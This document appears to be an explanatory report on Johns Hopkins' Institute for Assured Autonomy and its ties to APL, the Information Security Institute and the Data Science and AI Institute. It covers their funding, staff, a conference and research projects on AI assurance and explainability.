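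Kouskoulas and colleagues also ran into a problem like the one in RADICS. The main and backup controllers can work against each other, so the vehicle stays safe but never reaches its goal. They responded by trying to prove that the AI itself was safe, although this is too difficult in general and they worked with small neural networks. VALUES also aimed to combine learning with proofs of safety. Schmidt could hardly have kept the two lines of work entirely separate, even though one had university funding and the other was part of APL's own research and an Air Force project.

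### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

In March 2024, APL announced that it was one of more than 200 organizations in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The IAA led the university's involvement in the consortium.

APL also took part directly. Jane Pinelis, an AI engineer in its Asymmetric Operations Sector, promised the laboratory's expertise in assurance and risk management, while Bellingham talked about bringing together institutes, centers and laboratories from around Johns Hopkins. The IAA seems to have had a coordinating role, with APL as one of the main sources of technical knowledge. It is unclear from the announcement whether the IAA also coordinated APL's part, because "the university's involvement" could either include APL, which is a division of the university, or be separate from APL's involvement.

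The consortium's political backing has since changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order mentioned in APL's announcement, and that June the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes didn't necessarily end the consortium or Johns Hopkins' part in it, but APL's announcement doesn't show who, if anyone, now represents the university there.

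### The conflict-of-interest question

APL builds autonomous systems for the military and also helps run the IAA, which studies whether people can trust such systems, so APL has an interest in what the IAA finds. This concern is an inference from APL's two roles. APL's announcements and the Air Force's articles on these programs don't raise it.

APL has a large and long-standing stake in defense autonomy. Johns Hopkins APL's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the Tomahawk cruise missile, which APL engineers helped to guide, as the first long-range, autonomous, precision-guided weapon. More recently, APL has written software that lets uncrewed Navy boats make complex decisions without human help.

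Johns Hopkins APL wrote in the 2023 annual report that the IAA's role is critical because people won't use autonomy they don't trust. This could mean that the institute should find out which systems deserve trust, or that it should help systems win enough trust to be used. That gives some reason for concern, because the two aims conflict when the institute finds that a system isn't ready. According to the report, APL was also building on IAA research to help government sponsors, with examples including a Navy science plan and a road map for the Navy's investments in autonomy. The IAA's projects had led to 14 proposals that won outside funding, but the report doesn't identify the funders.

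APL's experience building autonomous systems can help it test them, because people who build such systems know how they fail. In a set of slides, Johns Hopkins APL (2018) recalled that its engineers were often asked to "prove" that their own autonomy software had no fatal flaw. This led them to rethink how to test autonomous systems, and APL then received funding to develop TACE. APL also generally can't compete for production contracts, so it has less to gain from a weapon's sales than a manufacturer does.

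The IAA's first projects don't look like an attempt to reassure customers either. Each had a leader from the Whiting School, and the RADICS paper states plainly where its method won't work. More importantly, the IAA funds research and doesn't certify APL's weapons; the conflict would be much more serious if it did.

The more likely risk is that APL's interests influence which questions the institute studies. None of the first ten projects was mainly about when a weapon should be allowed to act without human involvement. This could be because the university's money was for a civilian institute, and the projects dealt with cars, hospitals and city traffic. But an APL employee, David Silberberg, led the selection, and APL's announcement of the projects doesn't explain how the institute would handle a proposal that might embarrass one of the laboratory's sponsors.

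## The Information Security Institute and the Data Science and AI Institute

Anton Dahbura was the IAA's clearest early tie to another campus institute. He helped run the IAA from its start, and in October 2020 Johns Hopkins APL described him as the executive director of ISI as well. He also had a research post in the university's computer science department.

### Dahbura's two posts

Dahbura kept both jobs when Bellingham took charge of the IAA. In May 2021, Johns Hopkins APL wrote that Dahbura would stay on as a director of the IAA and was still running ISI. He had both titles in *Tales of Frogs, Scorpions and AI/ML with Tony Dahbura*, a February 2023 episode of the podcast To The Point - Cybersecurity.

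APL's 2023 annual report still listed Dahbura among the IAA's leaders, and IAA posts from February and July 2025 linked him with the institute without giving his title. The podcast is the last dated evidence of his ISI post, so the shared appointment lasted at least from October 2020 to February 2023. It may well continue, since nothing suggests that he left ISI, but that is a guess.

During those years ISI had little need for a formal agreement to learn what the IAA was planning. Dahbura's two posts probably also help explain why ISI's master's program soon began to cover assured autonomy.

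### The CyberCorps award

The National Science Foundation (NSF) program CyberCorps Scholarship for Service pays for students to take cybersecurity degrees. In return, graduates work in cybersecurity for a federal, state, local or tribal government for as long as the scholarship supported them. ISI's master's degree in security informatics had this funding before the IAA existed. In 2022 NSF renewed the funding through award 2146254, subtitled "From Cybersecurity to Assured Autonomy".

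The award began on May 15, 2022, according to HigherGov's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)*, an entry in a database of government grants and contracts. NSF first committed $1,497,530, then later raised the total to $3,349,376 and moved the end date from April 30, 2027 to April 30, 2028. NSF may have been paying a planned sum in installments, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the program grew.

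The entry doesn't include the number of students, but an apparently older award offers a rough guide. Hoffman, in *Johns Hopkins University Receives NSF Grant to Train Students on Cybersecurity*, reported a five-year, $2.2 million grant for up to four ISI students a year. If that meant four new students each year, the grant could support 20 people at about $110,000 each. At the same cost per student, the current award would support about 30. Tuition and scholarship length may have changed, so the true number could be quite different.

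The students are supposed to learn about both AI for security and the security of AI. The first includes software that learns to recognize a break-in on a computer network. The second is about protecting such software from an attacker who feeds it misleading data. The university planned to teach these subjects through seminars, courses and research projects, and to share the material with other institutions, including historically Black colleges and universities.

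The award is the strongest evidence of joint work between ISI and the IAA. According to its description, it should lead to new courses and research at both institutes and at the university's Mathematical Institute for Data Science. The IAA's specific role is to connect the master's program with the university's work on AI. The description also refers to a national education model within "ISI/IAA", as if the two were a single unit for this purpose.

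The award doesn't show that ISI and IAA are a single unit in any other way. NSF pays the university, so neither institute is funding the other, and the award gives neither one authority over the other's staff or budget. The description is a plan from the start of the project, so it is good evidence of what the university promised NSF, but it doesn't show which courses ISI later taught or how many IAA researchers took part.

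NSF has since moved the whole program in a similar direction, expanding the scholarships to cover AI and renaming them CyberAICorps for fiscal year 2026. NSF named 14 institutions in the first round of awards, and Johns Hopkins was not one of them. This probably means little for ISI, which already had an award running to 2028 and may not have applied.

### Security at ISI, safety at the IAA

The award's description calls assured autonomy a field that "merges cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". This is narrower than the definition from LaPointe and colleagues, although Dahbura was a co-author. Their definition also covers accidents, ethics and how machines behave around people. The narrower wording suits a cybersecurity scholarship and the work of ISI, whose entry with the Maryland Tech Council doesn't mention the physical safety of machines.

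Suppose a hospital buys a robot that delivers medicines. A graduate of ISI's program would be well prepared to ask whether an outsider could break into the robot, change a dose or copy patients' records. The IAA has to ask that too, along with questions that arise even without an attack, such as whether the robot will misread a smudged label, whether nurses will stop checking its work, and who is responsible if a patient gets the wrong drug.

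The IAA's first ten projects had the same breadth. Two of them, on tricking image recognition and on privacy and fairness in medical and automotive AI, would have fitted easily at ISI. A security institute seems less likely to have funded the research on polite robots or public opinion about self-driving cars. ISI also runs a degree program, which the IAA doesn't seem to do, though the IAA contributes seminars and research projects for students.

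### The conference on assured autonomy

In March 2022 the IAA, APL and IEEE, a professional society for engineers, launched the IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy. It had begun in 2019 as an internal Johns Hopkins event, according to APL. Lanier Watkins of APL, who also co-led the IAA's project on drone traffic, chaired the conference.

Watkins described autonomy as a scale that runs from level one, where a person has to intervene directly, to level four, where a machine creates and approves its own rules. He thought everyone wanted to get to level four right away, before they knew how to check that such a machine was working on its user's behalf. LaPointe hoped the conference would bring together researchers who worked on separate parts of this problem and rarely met.

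APL staff did much of the organizing. Besides Watkins, they included the program chair, Chris Rouff, and four members of the program committee. The conference co-chair came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the program co-chair from Amazon. APL's announcement doesn't mention ISI.

Watkins did have a post at ISI. His biography on the teaching site Coursera says he is the institute's assistant technical director and holds a secondary appointment there as an associate research professor. The *Journal of Information Warfare* biography, *Lanier Watkins*, lists him as both a member of APL's Asymmetric Operations Sector and an associate research scientist at ISI. This shared appointment between APL and ISI is independent of Dahbura's. Both biographies are undated, so they don't establish that Watkins held the ISI post when he chaired the conference. The different titles suggest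 that he was at ISI long enough to be promoted.

The conference continued for at least two more editions.

| Year | Dates | Place | Known Johns Hopkins role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | March 22–24 | Online | The IAA and APL launched it with IEEE |
| 2023 | June 6–8 | APL, in Laurel | APL hosted and supported it |
| 2024 | October 10–11 | Vanderbilt University, in Nashville | Unclear |

APL had announced the first conference as a two-day event, but the published proceedings (IEEE, 2022) list three days. CPS-VO's *ICAA 2023*, a listing for the second conference on a website for researchers, names APL as a supporter and doesn't mention the IAA. By then the organizers included people from Vanderbilt and Ulster University, and the following year's meeting moved to Vanderbilt. The conference seems to have started as the IAA's project and then come to be run by a wider group of researchers. That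 is more or less what LaPointe wanted, but it makes the later meetings weak evidence of what the IAA was doing.

The 2023 call for papers shows how closely security and safety can be connected. The ICAA organizers wanted research on how to detect, respond to and recover from failures of safety, security or privacy, including how to distinguish a data breach from harmless noise. If a drone's position readings suddenly jump, for instance, someone may be tampering with them or the sensor may be unreliable, and the drone may have to react before anyone finds out which.

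### The plan for DSAI

DSAI is a much larger undertaking than ISI or the IAA. When the university launched it in August 2023, Fore and Suarez (2023) reported in *Johns Hopkins launches new institute to bring A.I. tech to students* that it would bring in more than 100 faculty members, most of them in the engineering school. The Baltimore Banner later reported that the university planned to hire 110 people, 80 for the Whiting School and 30 as Bloomberg Distinguished Professors, like Bellingham.

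Johns Hopkins already had many groups working on AI and data, and DSAI was meant to give them a center. "We had a lot of suburbs," Rama Chellappa, one of its two interim directors, told the Banner. "We didn't have a downtown." Officials expected a central institute to be more efficient, with common practices and stronger safeguards.

Administrators took the university's COVID-19 dashboard, the online map that tracked the pandemic, as their model for collaboration across the whole university. A single engineering center launched the dashboard in January 2020, and APL joined as the data and the number of visitors grew. So APL was part of the case for DSAI from early on, at least as an example of what the laboratory and the campus could do together.

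In August 2025, DSAI added 22 faculty members to the more than 150 already affiliated with it. That autumn, Baltimore Fishbowl reported that the Whiting School had filled nearly half of its 80 positions and that the university hoped to finish the institute's two buildings by 2029.

The Whiting School runs the IAA with APL and employs most of DSAI's new faculty, so it has a large stake in both institutes. This overlap gives the IAA more possible collaborators without giving DSAI any authority over it.

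### A list that leaves out the IAA

The Baltimore Banner named five existing programs that would contribute to DSAI: the AI-X Foundry and four centers that work on language and speech, engineering for health care, data-intensive science, and better government. The list does not include the IAA, ISI or APL.

The Banner introduced its list with "including", so the list was not meant to be complete, and their absence from it does not show that the university had excluded them. A few months earlier, Fore and Suarez had cited the IAA and the AI-X Foundry as evidence that Johns Hopkins was already committed to studying AI, but they did not call the IAA a contributor to DSAI. APL's annual report for the same year placed both the IAA and the planned institute at ISC.

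The omission may mean that officials didn't think of the IAA first when they described DSAI to a reporter. It doesn't prove that the two had no agreement, and it is even weaker evidence about later years, when DSAI had its own staff and program. DSAI's own list of centers would be better evidence than either article, but it would also need interpretation, because an "affiliated" center might share a budget with DSAI or only a web page.

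The IAA, not DSAI, led the university's part in the national AI safety consortium in March 2024. DSAI had only interim leaders then, so the university may have had no real choice between the two.

### Mark Dredze and the project on explaining AI

DSAI's first permanent director is Mark Dredze, a computer scientist who joined the Hopkins faculty in 2009 and is known for using social media data to study public health. He was interim deputy director before the university chose him after an international search, and he took over on November 1, 2025. The job advertisement, Johns Hopkins University's *Director of the Data Science, AI, and Translation Institute*, describes the director as a scientific leader who also oversees the institute's operations and finances.

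Dredze had received IAA money five years earlier, when he and Anna Buczak of APL led one of the first ten projects, on explaining the decisions of deep learning systems. These AI systems learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. Their designers can see all the values but usually can't tell from them why a system made a particular decision.

According to Johns Hopkins APL, the researchers planned to explore three methods: identifying which inputs cause a decision, generating rules that describe what the system does, and selecting short passages of text that justify a prediction.

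For example, a hospital might use AI to predict which patients will have to return within a month. With the causal method, researchers could test whether the prediction changes when they alter only a patient's age. A rule might be that the system predicts a return for anyone over 75 who has already had two hospital stays that year. A text summary might consist of the two sentences in the doctor's notes that best support the prediction.

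These explanations can disagree. The two sentences may seem convincing to a doctor even if the system ignored them and relied on the patient's postcode. A rule may match the system's decisions in nearly every case and still fail for an unusual patient, for whom an explanation would matter most. The causal method comes closest to describing what the system does, but is difficult to use when inputs are connected, as age and illness are.

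While the work was under way, APL predicted that the project would advance the field significantly and ultimately earn people's trust. The announcement is evidence that Dredze and Buczak worked together with IAA support, but it includes no test results to show how well their methods worked.

The project is weak evidence of a tie between the IAA and DSAI because the grant was due to end in early 2022, more than a year before the university announced DSAI and more than three years before Dredze became director. Baltimore Fishbowl also lists him as affiliated with APL, without a title or date. That affiliation is more current than the grant, but it connects him to APL rather than to the IAA.

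### Bellingham's role at DSAI

James Bellingham is a stronger link, because he seems to have held senior posts at the IAA and the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute at the same time. On October 31, 2025, the Data Science and AI Institute congratulated him on a new book and called him its "Director of Research, Safety and Assurance". The program for a space workshop that December still listed him as the IAA's executive director.

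This matters more than Dredze's old grant, because both positions were current and safety and assurance are the IAA's subject. The title most likely means that Bellingham directs DSAI's research on safety and assurance, not all of its research. DSAI may have wanted the IAA's expertise without building a rival program. The university could also have been preparing to bring the IAA closer to DSAI, or even make it part of DSAI, but a job title in a social media post is very little evidence for that.

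DSAI used the title one day before Dredze took over, and Baltimore Fishbowl had reported that he would build his core leadership team over the following months. Since then, Bellingham may have stayed on, or the role may have changed or disappeared.

The institutes' other public activities in 2025 show less contact. In November DSAI shared a post about the rescue robots of Tinoosh Mohsenin, whom the IAA describes as one of its researchers. It also shared news about APL's new laboratory for AI in war games and about a study of image quality by Mathias Unberath and APL's Nathan Drenkow. These posts show only that DSAI's staff follow the other bodies' work.

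Their events and grants also seem to have been separate. In November 2025 DSAI held an evening of short talks with the university's business school. It also shared progress reports from four research teams that it and the school of arts and sciences had jointly funded the year before. The IAA ran its own seminars and graduate student short talks that autumn. Anqi Liu, who is in the computer science department with Dredze, spoke at an IAA seminar that November, but the invitation doesn't show that Liu was a member of either institute.

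The two institutes' interests may overlap more in future. Johns Hopkins has hired Gillian Hadfield as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance, a subject close to the IAA's work on policy. DSAI publicized the appointment, but it is unclear whether the post is one of the 30 in its hiring plan. The university does not seem to have announced in 2026 that it has merged the IAA with DSAI or placed one under the other.
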